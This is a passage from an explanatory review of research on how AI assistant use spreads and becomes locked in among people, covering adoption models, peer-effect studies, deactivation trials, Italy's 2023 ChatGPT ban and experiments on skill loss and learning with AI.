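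The paper does not solve this formula, but a small example shows how it can behave. Suppose checked work has a quality of 1 and takes an effort of 1. Unchecked work takes half the effort, and its quality falls steadily from 1 when hardly anyone works this way to 0.4 when everyone does. The bonus for working the same way as everyone else is 1.2.

Unchecked work is then always worth 2.0, because the growing bonus exactly offsets the falling quality. Checked work is worth 2.2 when everyone checks but only 1.0 to the last person still checking. The tipping point is 17%, below which the habit of skipping checks dies out and above which it spreads to everyone. Each worker then ends up only 0.2 worse off, but the quality of their output has dropped by 60%, and the people who use that output bear most of the loss.

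The paper describes two ways to avoid this. A lasting minority of careful users may keep the rest from becoming careless, or institutions could require people to disclose and check what AI produced. How long such a rule has to last depends on the game people are playing. In the example with a tipping point, the rule could lapse once nearly everyone checked, but in a prisoner's dilemma people would stop checking as soon as it lapsed.

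### Habits that carry over from easy tasks

A habit that helps in one part of a job can do damage in another. Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, modelled pairs of people who share the benefit of a joint product. Each person can do their part by hand, give it to AI or do nothing. Using AI takes less effort, and its work is as good as a person's at first. But the work gets worse as more people use AI, because developers train later models on text that earlier models wrote, a problem known as model collapse.

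The paper contrasts "busy-work", such as transcribing meetings, which is too tedious for anyone to do by hand, with "poetry", its label for creative work that people would do anyway. In its example, a joint product made by hand is worth 3. Each person's effort is 0.7 with AI, compared with 1.8 by hand for busy-work and 1.0 by hand for poetry. If everyone uses AI, the product's value drops by 1.5.

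For busy-work, AI raises everyone's net benefit from 0 to 0.80. For poetry, everyone writes by hand and gets 2.00 when there is no AI. The first person to use AI saves 0.3 in effort and loses nothing, so others follow until 40% of people use it. By then AI's output has become so much worse that everyone gets 1.88, including those who still write by hand. Baumann and colleagues proved that for this kind of task, whenever people settle into a mixture of human and AI work, all of them are worse off than they would be without AI. Still, a little AI use would be better than none. If only 10% of people used it for poetry, the average would be slightly above 2.00.

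The researchers then assumed that people form a single habit and use the same method for both tasks. The next table shows their model's solutions for people who split their time equally between the two tasks.

| | Each task decided separately | One habit for both tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| With AI | 1.34 | 0.95 |

When habits carry over, 93% of people use AI for poetry, compared with 40% when they decide separately. The paper compares the two figures in the right-hand column and finds a large loss. But the 1.60 depends on people without AI transcribing every meeting by hand, only because they write poetry by hand. If they left the transcription undone, they would get 1.00, which is hardly more than the 0.95. The loss from the habit is easier to see in the bottom row, where people who kept AI for transcription and decided separately about poetry would be well ahead.

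This trap has no hysteresis, because the model has only one stable outcome for any given costs and rate of model collapse. If AI became more expensive, use would fall back along the path it rose by. In this model, AI makes people worse off only if there is model collapse. So far, AI models have improved while their use has spread, so any damage from model collapse has been smaller than the gains from other improvements.

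### Stuck with too little use

People can also get stuck using a technology less fully than would benefit them as a group. In *The partial adoption trap*, Ercole (2026) studied doctors who use AI scribes, which transcribe consultations and write up the notes. Any doctor can use a scribe to save time on paperwork. But the larger gain, seeing more patients, requires new appointment schedules, which work only when booking staff and enough colleagues change too.

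In the model, doctors can reject the tool, adopt it partially or adopt it fully, and they tend to copy whoever is doing better. With illustrative numbers, partial adoption has a benefit of 3 and a drawback of 1, so it is worth 2 whatever other doctors do. Full adoption loses 5 to disruption and brings a private benefit of 1, plus a shared gain of 10 once enough colleagues have joined in. A doctor who adopts fully alone therefore ends up at −4, but if the whole clinic does so, each doctor gets 6. If the shared gain appears at 50% effective adoption, and each partial adopter counts for a fifth of a full one, the tipping point comes when about 38% of doctors adopt fully and the rest adopt partially. Below that, the full adopters give up and everyone goes back to using the scribe only for notes.

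Anyone who counted users would report 100% adoption and miss the problem. In Ercole's measure, effective adoption in this clinic is only 20%.

Distrust can remove the better outcome altogether. Suppose the total gain is 20 per doctor and the hospital would pass on half of it. If doctors expect to get only a quarter, the shared gain is worth 5 to them, less than the 6 they would lose through extra disruption and lost private benefit under full adoption. Full adoption would therefore not last even if everyone tried it. Because the gains never appear, the hospital cannot show that it would share them.

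A failed attempt may still help the next one. Ercole assumes that disruption fades while enough doctors take part and doesn't come back if they stop, so each attempt that gets past the threshold leaves less disruption for the next. This makes a long pilot more valuable than a fast rollout. The benefit disappears if doctors lose trust faster than the disruption fades.

Ercole has not fitted the model to data and assumes that full adoption would be much better. As with QWERTY, a hospital would need evidence before telling doctors that they are in a trap. Here, it would have to show that clinics with new schedules do better even after accounting for the disruption. Without that evidence, the doctors who use the scribe only for notes may be right to do so.

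### What students would pay for everyone to quit

If people use something mainly because others do, they should want much more money to quit alone than to quit together. Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel and colleagues tested this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023) with more than 1,000 American college students and real money at stake.

Students who used TikTok wanted an average of $59 to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while other students stayed on, and Instagram users wanted $47. If other students deactivated along with them, users were instead willing to pay an average of $28 for TikTok and $10 for Instagram. The researchers estimated that 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users would be better off if the product did not exist.

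The $59 a month overstates what TikTok was worth to its users, because much of it reflects their wish to avoid being left out. Users also differed from one another, and about a third of TikTok users were better off with the app.

Similarly, a student graded against classmates, or a worker whose deadlines assume that everyone uses AI, may use an assistant mostly to keep up. But someone who uses one to translate a letter from their landlord gets the same benefit however many other people use AI, and would want the same amount of money to stop, whether or not everyone else stopped too.

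The comparison with TikTok is also weaker after people quit. TikTok becomes duller when friends leave, so a group that quits together has less reason to return. An assistant works just as well when nobody else uses it. If a class agreed to write its essays unaided, a student who secretly kept using AI would gain a bigger advantage than before. Students might therefore pay for a class-wide agreement and still break it, so quitting AI as a group would take more enforcement than quitting TikTok.

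Researchers could ask people who use AI assistants the same two questions, one task at a time. If a student wanted $40 to give up AI for essays while classmates kept using it, but would pay $10 for the whole class to give it up, that would be evidence of a collective trap. If the student wanted $40 either way, the assistant would be useful in itself. A four-week test would still miss slower effects, such as fading skills or shrinking shared knowledge, because people can't price losses they haven't noticed.

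## Checking adoption data for a tipping point

Models with and without lock-in make opposite predictions about what happens when the pressure to use AI eases, but their adoption curves can look the same while use is still growing. To tell the models apart, researchers have to measure how fast people start using assistants, how fast they stop, and how both rates change as adoption rises. So far they have learned much more about starting than about stopping.

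### Why an S-shaped curve proves little

In the simple contagion model, with a transmission rate of 0.45 and an exit rate of 0.10 per month, adoption follows an S-shaped curve and levels off at 78%. Adoption follows the same curve if nobody ever quits but 22% of people will never use an assistant, whatever their colleagues do, and the other 78% copy each other at the same transmission rate. The curves match because 0.45x(1 − x) − 0.10x and 0.45x(0.78 − x) are the same expression, apart from rounding.

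If an employer cut the transmission rate to 0.20, adoption would fall to 50% in the first population. It would stay at 78% in the second, because nobody there quits.

Adoption can also follow an S-shaped curve when people don't influence each other. Suppose an assistant's success rate on office tasks rises by one point a month, and each worker starts using it once it is reliable enough for them. If workers require 70% on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points, adoption is 2% when the success rate is 50%, 16% at 60%, 50% at 70% and 84% at 80%.

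Marketing researchers often use the Bass model, which combines both routes. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (2026), a survey of such models, explains that one coefficient represents independent adoption and another represents imitation. The model fits the sales of many products well, but a good fit does not prove imitation, since sales can also speed up because a product steadily improves.

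### Working out the rates from individual records

Surveys that question different people each time show only the net change in use. In Gallup's surveys, the share of employees using AI at least a few times a week rose from 28% to 32% in six months. That rise could mean that 4% of employees started and nobody stopped, or that 20% started and 16% stopped.

Records that follow the same people over time show how many start using an assistant and how many stop. Suppose a company of 1,000 has 300 users, and in one month 63 of the 700 non-users start and 36 of the users stop. The monthly exit rate is about 12%. Each non-user has a 9% chance of starting that month. Dividing that by the adoption share of 0.30 gives a transmission rate of 0.30.

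That division assumes that colleagues caused all the starts. To check, the researcher needs the same figures at another level of adoption. If the chance of starting is 18% when adoption is 60%, the pattern fits contagion. If it is still 9%, people are starting for other reasons.

The same comparison for people who stop could reveal the reinforcement of independence, α. The table shows the monthly exit rate that each version of the model predicts, with δ at 0.10 and, in versions with reinforcement, α at 0.40.

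| Adoption share | No reinforcement | Support fades in proportion | Support fades with the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

Only the pattern in the last column can produce lock-in. At 10% adoption it looks much like the pattern in the middle column, so to tell the two apart, researchers would need plenty of data from groups where about half the people use AI.

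If skill loss matters, the records must also include unaided skill. An average for the whole workforce would not be enough, because the growth of adoption in Lambiotte's model depends on the average skill of non-users, or on something close to their median if people copy only those who do better than themselves.

### Do people pick up the habit from colleagues?

In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied the use of Copilot CLI among tens of thousands of software engineers at Microsoft between January and April 2026. Copilot CLI lets an engineer direct an AI agent by typing commands. Each week, the researchers looked at which engineers tried it for the first time and which of their colleagues had used it in the previous two weeks. The table compares engineers who had such colleagues with engineers who had none.

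| Who was already using the tool | Odds of trying it | Odds of keeping it up |
|---|---|---|
| At least a quarter of the people they swap code reviews with | +54% | Similar rise |
| More than a quarter of the people under the same manager's manager | +216% | +66% |
| Their own manager | +82% | +22% |

If an engineer with no such colleagues had a 2% chance of trying the tool in a given week, an increase of 216% in the odds would raise that chance to about 6%.

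The link was much stronger for the wider department than for engineers who review each other's code. This is odd if people learn by watching each other, because reviewers see each other's work closely. A senior manager who promoted the tool to everyone below them would produce this pattern. The researchers adjusted for differences between Microsoft's broad divisions, but that would not remove the effect of a push within one department.

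They also say that they cannot separate the influence of peers from the similarity between them. Suppose 80% of programmers and 10% of receptionists use an assistant, and everyone decides independently. Programmers mostly sit with programmers, so their neighbours are mostly users, and an analyst who ignored occupation would find a large peer effect where none exists. This worry is realistic because *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) found that the extent to which AI can do an occupation's tasks strongly predicts which European workers use it, even among people with similar skills in similar organizations.

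Beliefs about other people's use raise the same problem. In a college survey, *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), students estimated on average that 64.5% of their peers regularly used AI for schoolwork. Groups that used AI more also gave higher estimates, but the researchers could not tell whether the belief led to the use or the reverse.

An employer's mandate can look even more like contagion. Suppose a department of 100 people sends ten staff a week on a compulsory AI course, and they start using the assistant straight away. A non-user's chance of starting is 10% in the first week and 20% once half the department has taken the course, because ten of the remaining 50 start that week. The chance rises with adoption, as in an epidemic, but the course timetable caused every start.

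Microsoft came close to creating such a case. Shortly after the end of April 2026, it told most engineers with licences for Claude Code, a rival tool, that the licences would end in about a month and that they should move to Copilot CLI. Murphy-Hill and colleagues ended their data before then, because the engineers who moved would have looked like people who had chosen Copilot CLI themselves.

Random assignment can help separate these explanations. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, ran a six-month trial in 66 large firms, where half of 7,137 workers received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into office software. Colleagues' access made little difference. Having 12% of close colleagues licensed, the typical level, rather than none went with an increase of only 0.65 percentage points in the share of weeks a person used the tool. The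 firm mattered much more, explaining about 26% of the variation in use, compared with 12% for workers' earlier habits.

This is some evidence against strong person-to-person spread, but the trial tested only the early stage of that spread. The typical worker had just one close colleague with a licence, so the trial couldn't show what happens when half a team uses the tool. The 0.65 points also may not be a causal effect, because the trial randomized workers' own access and not the number of their colleagues who had it.

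In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) varied the apparent level of AI use in an experiment with about 2,000 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain. They measured what parents would pay for a teenager's three-month subscription to an AI assistant. Parents would pay over 60% more when the share of other teenagers using AI appeared to be 80% instead of 20%. The higher share did not raise their opinion of the AI's quality, so the researchers attribute the effect to social pressure. Information about possible harm to skills barely changed what parents would pay, but it made them more willing to support restrictions in schools.

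This is good evidence that other people's use affects demand. It doesn't give a transmission rate, because a parent who would pay more may still not buy, and a teenager with a subscription may not use it.

A more direct test was due to take place at four technical high schools in Mexico in May and June 2026. *AI Adoption Spillovers* (Balmori, Cristia and Talamas Marcos, 2026) describes a plan to seat students at random for computer-based tests and record every screen. Students who sit behind more classmates can see more of them using AI. Two of the schools encourage AI use in the tests and two forbid it. The registered plan gives no results yet. With at most 304 test sittings in the schools that encourage AI, the researchers expected to detect a difference of about 15 percentage points, so they could miss a smaller effect. The experiment would also show only whether students copy each other's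 use of AI during a test, not whether the habit lasts.

Researchers can also encourage some people to use a tool and watch whether the habit spreads to others. Gallegos (2026), in *Guidance Over Adoption*, sent messages about a course assistant to a third of the students in an econometrics course in Chile. The messages raised reported use by 11 percentage points compared with the other students, who could also use the assistant and hear about it from classmates. Such spread makes the gap between the groups smaller than the messages' true effect. To measure it, Gallegos asked students how they had learned of the assistant. But every class had roughly the same share of encouraged students, so the trial could not compare classes with many encouraged students to classes with few. A trial designed to measure spread would encourage 10% of students in some classes and 60% in others, then follow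 those who received no message.

Outside events can also serve as natural experiments. *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration* (2025) studied academics who moved from the social network X to its rival Bluesky. When Brazil blocked X in 2024, about 7% of the Brazilian academics in the data moved within 30 days, compared with 0.37% across the whole network. The researchers then looked at academics abroad who had formed ties to Brazilians before the ban. The ban did not apply to them, so if those with more Brazilian contacts moved more often, influence was the likely reason. The estimates for followers are probably too high, because the groups being compared had already begun to diverge slightly before the ban. When a company withdraws an AI assistant from its staff, researchers could similarly track people at other companies who work with them.

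### How many people stop?

Many records of AI use cannot show whether people have stopped. One of the two measures in *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a study of home internet browsing, counts a household as an adopter if it has ever used ChatGPT. This is reasonable because a household that disappears from the browsing data may have moved to a phone app or a different assistant. But a count of people who have ever used something cannot fall. In the simple contagion model, it would climb toward 100% while regular use stayed at 78%.

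In the trial by Dillon and colleagues, 55% of the workers with a licence used Copilot in the first weeks. The share then fell and held steady at around 37% in the last two months. Some people had probably tried it once out of curiosity, and some firms had offered training at the start.

The drop from 55% to 37% is not an exit rate, because many people used Copilot on and off and some may have switched to ChatGPT. The typical worker with a licence used Copilot in 39% of weeks, and under 2% used it every week. A study could count a person as having quit after eight weeks without using any assistant. The eight-week cutoff is a judgement, and it means that nobody can be counted as quitting in the last eight weeks of the data.

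Murphy-Hill and colleagues counted engineers as retained if they used Copilot CLI on at least five days in the two weeks after first trying it. Engineers who had used Copilot in their code editor on 60 or more days had 83% higher odds of trying the new tool, but were 12% to 15% less likely to keep using it. These engineers already had a familiar alternative, so someone who abandons one AI tool may still rely on AI. To measure exit from AI itself, researchers need records for every assistant a person uses.

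Asking people to stop using AI for a while shows more about habits. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked frequent users in South Korea to go without language models for four working days. Ten people completed the study. Some put tasks off until they could use AI again, so they delayed their use rather than giving it up. Others accepted lower-quality work. Participants had come to see asking colleagues for help as burdening those colleagues, though two found human help better than AI. One said of language models that "you're the only one losing out if you don't" use them. This fits the idea that norms help to spread AI use, but a rate can't be estimated from ten heavy users.

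In a much larger trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked more than 30 AI assistants on the browsers of 625 American ChatGPT users, for two weeks in one group and one day in the other. Two weeks after the block ended, the two-week group reported spending less time on AI than the one-day group, by 0.43 standard deviations. Logs shared by some participants showed that the two-week group had spent 68 fewer minutes on ChatGPT than before the trial, but this change did not differ significantly from that in the one-day group.

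So a two-week break may weaken the habit a little, but the logs are also consistent with no effect. The trial included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which leaves out those who would find it hardest to stop, and only 442 participants answered the later survey. Participants also went back to schools or workplaces where other people had kept using AI, so the trial did not test what would happen if a whole office stopped together.

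The trial also tested half of the feedback in Wang's model, where reliance on AI weakens human relationships and weaker relationships increase reliance. People blocked from ChatGPT for two weeks saw more people in person and felt 0.10 standard deviations less lonely, although they had used it mostly for practical tasks, which supports the first link. The feedback also requires lonelier people to use AI more or find it harder to quit, which the trial did not test.

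### Italy's ban on ChatGPT in 2023

On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. It lifted the ban in late April, after ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, responded to them. ChatGPT was only five months old, so the episode is now mainly of historical interest, but it is a rare case of a whole country losing access.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared more than 8,000 developers in Italy, Austria and France on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. In the first two working days of Italy's ChatGPT ban, Italians with a listed employer or other organization became about half as likely to release software. About 2.4% of developers released something on a normal day, so the drop was about 1.2 percentage points, and it disappeared after two days. Google searches for virtual private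 networks, which can hide a user's location, rose in Italy, as did use of Tor, another tool for getting round blocks.

Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced this paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which used more data and reached different conclusions. It covered over 36,000 developers and added Spain to the comparison. It found that the ban had no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced developers, though they did slightly less routine work. Less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days. *Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the ban, estimated that productivity in Italy fell by 8.7% in the first week.

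The ban is weak evidence about productivity because the results depend so heavily on the choice of developers and measures. It is even weaker evidence about lock-in, because the studies measured coding output, not how many people used ChatGPT before, during and long after the ban. Many Italians could also get round the block, and other assistants, including Claude and GitHub Copilot, were still available. A return to normal coding within days could mean that people had regained access to ChatGPT, switched tools or never depended on it much.

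### Similar groups at different levels

If AI use has two stable levels, some groups should settle at a low level and similar groups at a high one, with few in between. In the trial by Dillon and colleagues, firms' average weekly use ranged from 6% to 75%, but this is weak evidence of two stable levels because the firms also differed in industry, and probably in training and management. Firms with different conditions would settle at different levels in the simple contagion model too. To find two stable levels, researchers would need many groups with the same tools and rules, followed until their use stopped changing. Small teams are unsuitable because chance alone can push them to extremes.

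A stronger test is to check the direction in which each group's adoption moves. The next table compares monthly changes in adoption in two models that both settle at 70%. The simple model has β = 0.10 and δ = 0.03. The model with reinforcement uses the values from the worked example, β = 0.45, δ = 0.10 and α = 0.40.

| Starting adoption | Simple contagion, points per month | With reinforcement, points per month |
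|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| 30% | +1.2 | +0.6 |
| 50% | +1.0 | +1.3 |
| 60% | +0.6 | +1.0 |
| 80% | −0.8 | −2.1 |

In both models, adoption takes about 30 months to climb from 30% to 60%, so someone with data only from 30% onward would have little chance of telling them apart. But in groups that start below the tipping point of 18%, use grows in one model and shrinks in the other.

A decline in use would still be hard to see. In the model with reinforcement, a company of 1,000 people with 100 users has about 40 people starting and 42 stopping each month. Chance typically adds or removes about nine users, far more than the expected loss of two. A researcher would need about 90 such monthly records to be fairly confident that use was shrinking. Failed rollouts are also easy to overlook, because companies tend to publish their successes.

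### A temporary shock with a lasting effect

Suppose two similar offices each have a few AI users, and one gets free licences until a quarter of its staff use AI. After the offer ends, the gap in use between the offices closes if they have only one stable level of use, but it can stay or grow if they have two.

The data have to cover a comparison group and a long period after the shock, because slow quitting also leaves a gap for years. The comparison office must have had at least a few users. Even in the simple contagion model, an office with no users stays at zero because there is nobody to copy, while one that received free licences keeps its users. Conditions must also return to what they were before the shock. If the office keeps the training and templates from the free period, its higher use may reflect better support.

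A shock that has no lasting effect doesn't rule out lock-in either, because it may have been too small or too short. In Lambiotte's simulations, making AI's advantage last slightly longer changed the outcome from no lasting effect to complete lock-in.

### Different thresholds going up and coming down

To see whether adoption takes off at one point and collapses at another, researchers would have to record it while conditions become more favourable to AI and then less favourable. The changing condition could be price, access rules or deadlines. Data from a single price rise are not enough without data from when the price was falling.

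Adoption that responds slowly to a change in conditions can look locked in. This can happen even in the simple contagion model, which has no hysteresis. With an exit rate of 0.10, adoption after six months is 24% if β rises from 0.12 to 0.20, and 62% if β falls from 0.45 to 0.20. After three years, the 38-point gap has narrowed to 3 points, with adoption at 47% and 50%, because both levels are approaching 50%. Researchers can test for delay by waiting to see whether the gap closes, or by comparing fast and slow changes in conditions. A gap caused by delay shrinks when conditions change more slowly, while a gap caused by hysteresis remains.

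An assistant may also improve between the price rise and the price cut. Adoption could then stay higher at the same price just because the product is better.

### Slower recovery near a threshold

A population close to a tipping point should take longer to return to its usual level of use after a disturbance, just as a marble takes longer to roll back after a nudge when its hollow becomes shallower. In the worked example with reinforcement, low use becomes unstable above a β of 0.50. The table shows how long it takes for the number of extra users to halve after a free trial briefly adds a few to a population with almost none.

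| β | Time for half the extra users to go |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3.5 months |
| 0.40 | 7 months |
| 0.45 | 14 months |
| 0.49 | 5 years 9 months |

Researchers would need frequent measurements over a long period that included several similar disturbances, such as trials, holidays or outages. Near the threshold, recovery from a disturbance takes so long that the product, the staff and the rules would probably change before it was complete.

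Slower recovery also doesn't show what will happen past the threshold. The simple contagion model has no jump, but half the extra users also take almost six years to leave when β is 0.09 and δ is 0.10. People may also stop using the tool more slowly because it has become more useful to them. And a large push, such as an employer installing an assistant on every laptop, can carry a group past its tipping point without recovery slowing beforehand.

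### What a committed quarter can do

The best-known experimental evidence for social tipping points comes from a naming game, not from the use of tools. In 2018 the sociologist Damon Centola and three co-authors reported an online experiment with 194 people in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, two people saw a picture of a face, and each suggested a name for it. They earned money if the names matched. After a group had settled on a name, the researchers added people who were told to keep using a different one. Minorities smaller than about a quarter of the group failed to change its choice, but when they reached about a quarter, most or all of the others switched.

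Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) report in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* that estimates of this critical share usually fall between 20% and 30%. A minority can win because people remember only some of their encounters. Suppose each person uses whichever name most of their last three partners used. If a quarter of the group is committed to the new name, there is a 16% chance that at least two of the three were committed. If a tenth is committed, the chance is 3%. Each person who switches makes others more likely to switch. If people remember 12 partners instead, the chance that most of them were committed is only about 1% when a quarter of the group is committed, so longer memories make the old name harder to replace.

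The critical share is therefore not a constant of human behaviour. In simulations by Shymanski and colleagues, a committed minority moves around a network and everyone else follows the majority of their neighbours. The minority won in most set-ups given enough time, and won faster when its members moved more.

The experiment shows that a committed minority can overturn a habit in real people, not just in equations. But its participants' only reason to choose a name was to match their partner, while many people use an assistant for reasons that have nothing to do with matching anyone. Nobody in the experiment lost a skill or had to pay for the new option, and the committed members kept to their choice because the researchers had told them to.

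We therefore can't conclude that an office will tip when 25% of staff use AI, or return to unaided work when 25% refuse it. In the worked example with reinforcement, the tipping point can lie anywhere from just above zero to 50% adoption, depending on β. The experiment is more relevant to conventions around AI, such as whether colleagues expect each other to disclose its use, because people do gain from following the same convention.

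### Has anyone fitted a model with two stable levels?

Nobody appears to have fitted a bistable model to data on AI use. The abstract of *Large-Language Models as a Cognitive Virus* does not mention one. Envisioning's *Cognitive Virus* (2026), a glossary entry from a technology research institute, describes the model's transitions as illustrative, not measured. Lambiotte's results come from equations and simulations.

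Researchers have fitted simpler models to AI adoption. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) describes the literature as surprisingly underdeveloped but lists several models, including an epidemic-style model of AI and other digital technologies at over 380,000 firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. In the mathematical framework of *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025), adoption rises as assistants become more reliable, are built into the tools people already use and can carry out tasks as agents. Adoption can grow this way without people influencing one another.

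Fitting a bistable model (one with two stable levels of use) to one company's curve would prove little, since both models in the earlier table climb from 30% to 60% in about 30 months and then settle at 70%. A convincing study would estimate each model's rates from some groups and then predict what happens to others, including groups that start with very few users and groups that lose access. If the bistable model predicted which of those groups recovered and a simple contagion model couldn't, that would be evidence of a tipping point.

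## Measuring lost skills and their recovery

Records of AI use don't show how well people would manage without it. The models of skill loss also need estimates of how fast unaided skill fades and how fast it returns. Researchers can measure both by taking the assistant away and testing people, as long as they also have results from similar people who never used it.

### How to test for a lost skill

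Suppose a company wants to know whether drafting reports with an AI assistant weakens its analysts' writing. It tests 200 analysts without AI, then picks 100 of them at random to use the assistant for six months while the rest work unaided. It then withdraws the assistant, tests everyone again, and repeats the test after another month in which nobody uses AI. The average scores in the table are illustrative.

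| | Before | Just after withdrawal | A month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the assistant | 80 | 68 | 77 |
| Worked unaided | 80 | 78 | 79 |

The users' scores dropped by 12 points. The other analysts' scores dropped by 2, perhaps because the second test was harder, so using the assistant accounts for the other 10. A month later that gap has shrunk to 2 points, so practice has closed four fifths of it. If the gap keeps shrinking at the same proportional rate, it halves about every 13 days.

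Without a comparison group, a company would have blamed the assistant for all 12 points. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), which sets out a protocol for such tests, describes a study in which people's accuracy on new items, measured right after they used AI, declined over several weeks. Everyone in the study used AI, so tiredness or harder items could also explain the decline.

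The comparison group must also work without AI. In a pilot for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 35% of the people who were supposed to work unaided used AI anyway. In a second pilot, with stricter warnings, about 25% still did. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings. Hidden AI use can make a loss look smaller than it is, because people in both groups are relying on AI.

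Testing people more than once after they lose access to the assistant would show how relearning works, which models of skill loss differ on. Suppose someone has 2% of full skill left and regains 50% after eight weeks of practice. If the speed of relearning depends only on how much skill is missing, they should be at about 30% after four weeks. If it also depends on how much skill is left, they should be at about 13%.

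Most experiments so far have tested people learning something new. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) separates people whose skill at a task is still forming from people who already have it. An experienced programmer learning an unfamiliar tool can be in the first group. A low score among learners means they learned less than they could have. It doesn't show persistent dependence in Solé's sense, which requires losing an ability the person once had.

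### Learners who let AI do the work

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, students practised, and then everyone took an exam without help. Some classes practised with GPT Base, a plain chat interface to OpenAI's GPT-4 model. Others used GPT Tutor, which had the correct solutions, notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints without giving away the answer. The rest had only their books and notes.

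| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores and left exam scores practically unchanged. Students who had used GPT Base did not think they had learned less.

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a preprint, reports that GPT Base, which ran on GPT-4 in 2023, solved the practice problems correctly only 51% of the time. The researchers found, however, that exam scores were lower mainly because students asked for the answer and skipped the reasoning, rather than because of these mistakes. A more accurate assistant would therefore not fix the problem, and might make it worse by giving students less reason to check.

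Shen and Tamkin studied 52 programmers who were learning Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. Half could use an AI assistant while they completed two coding tasks, and then everyone took a quiz without one. The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The group with AI did not complete the tasks significantly faster.

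The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which was probably good practice. People need this skill to check code that an assistant has written.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), 1,222 adults took part in three experiments on fractions and reading. In the first, people solved 12 fraction problems with or without OpenAI's GPT-5. The AI group then lost access to it without warning and solved 57% of three further problems, while the comparison group solved 74%.

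Part of that gap came from how the researchers selected participants. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, a test that weak participants could easily pass with AI. In the second experiment, they selected people with a short test before anyone had AI. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, which is probably closer to the true effect.

A lower score can also mean that people tried less hard. In the first experiment, the AI group skipped 20% of the final problems, while the comparison group skipped 11%. Pay did not depend on correct answers, so participants lost no money by skipping questions. The analysts in the earlier example would have more reason to persist if the tests affected their appraisals. A researcher who wants to measure skill alone should pay for correct answers and count skipped questions separately.

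### When AI help improves later work without it

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students in randomly chosen computer labs could use AI. Everyone then took a test without AI and came back about a week later for another test and an essay, again without AI.

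On the first test, students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they scored 3.9 points higher than the others, who averaged 50.0%. The later gain is less certain, because a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time if AI had no effect. Students with AI access were also more likely to break the rules during the first test, and excluding rule-breakers reduces the gain on that test by up to about half, depending on how the researchers identified them. Nobody broke the rules in the second session.

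Other experiments also found gains or no harm. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a study of 274 people, ChatGPT's hints on mathematics problems raised scores by 17%, compared with 1.85% for people who got no help. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps* (2026) tested adults on a problem-solving task, then asked follow-up questions without the AI. Less educated adults who had used AI did slightly better on these questions than those who hadn't, and more educated adults who had used it did no worse. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other studies of AI and learning and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations in test scores, enough to move a student from the middle of a class to about the 58th percentile.

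These results are compatible with Bastani's because people can ask the same assistant to explain things or to do the work for them. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers in their study and identified six patterns of AI use.

| How the programmer used the assistant | Programmers | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% |
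| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 65% |
| Had the assistant write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Began with questions and ended by delegating | 4 | 35% |
| Had the assistant find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% |

The first three groups did about as well as the programmers who had no AI, or better. The first and fourth groups both had the assistant write their code, so a record of that code would barely distinguish them. The difference in their results came from the questions they asked afterwards.

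Contractor and Reyes found a similar split. Students who had AI write for them handed in essays rated 1.50 standard deviations above those of students without AI. A week later, writing unaided, they scored slightly below the students who had not had AI. But this result comes from only about seven students.

Because people chose how to use the assistant, the patterns may partly reflect differences between people. In Liu's second experiment, participants who had AI but said they didn't use it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the comparison group, which also worked without AI. AI use cannot explain this difference, so people who ignore an assistant may be more able or more determined. Likewise, programmers who ask about concepts may be people who would have learned the library anyway.

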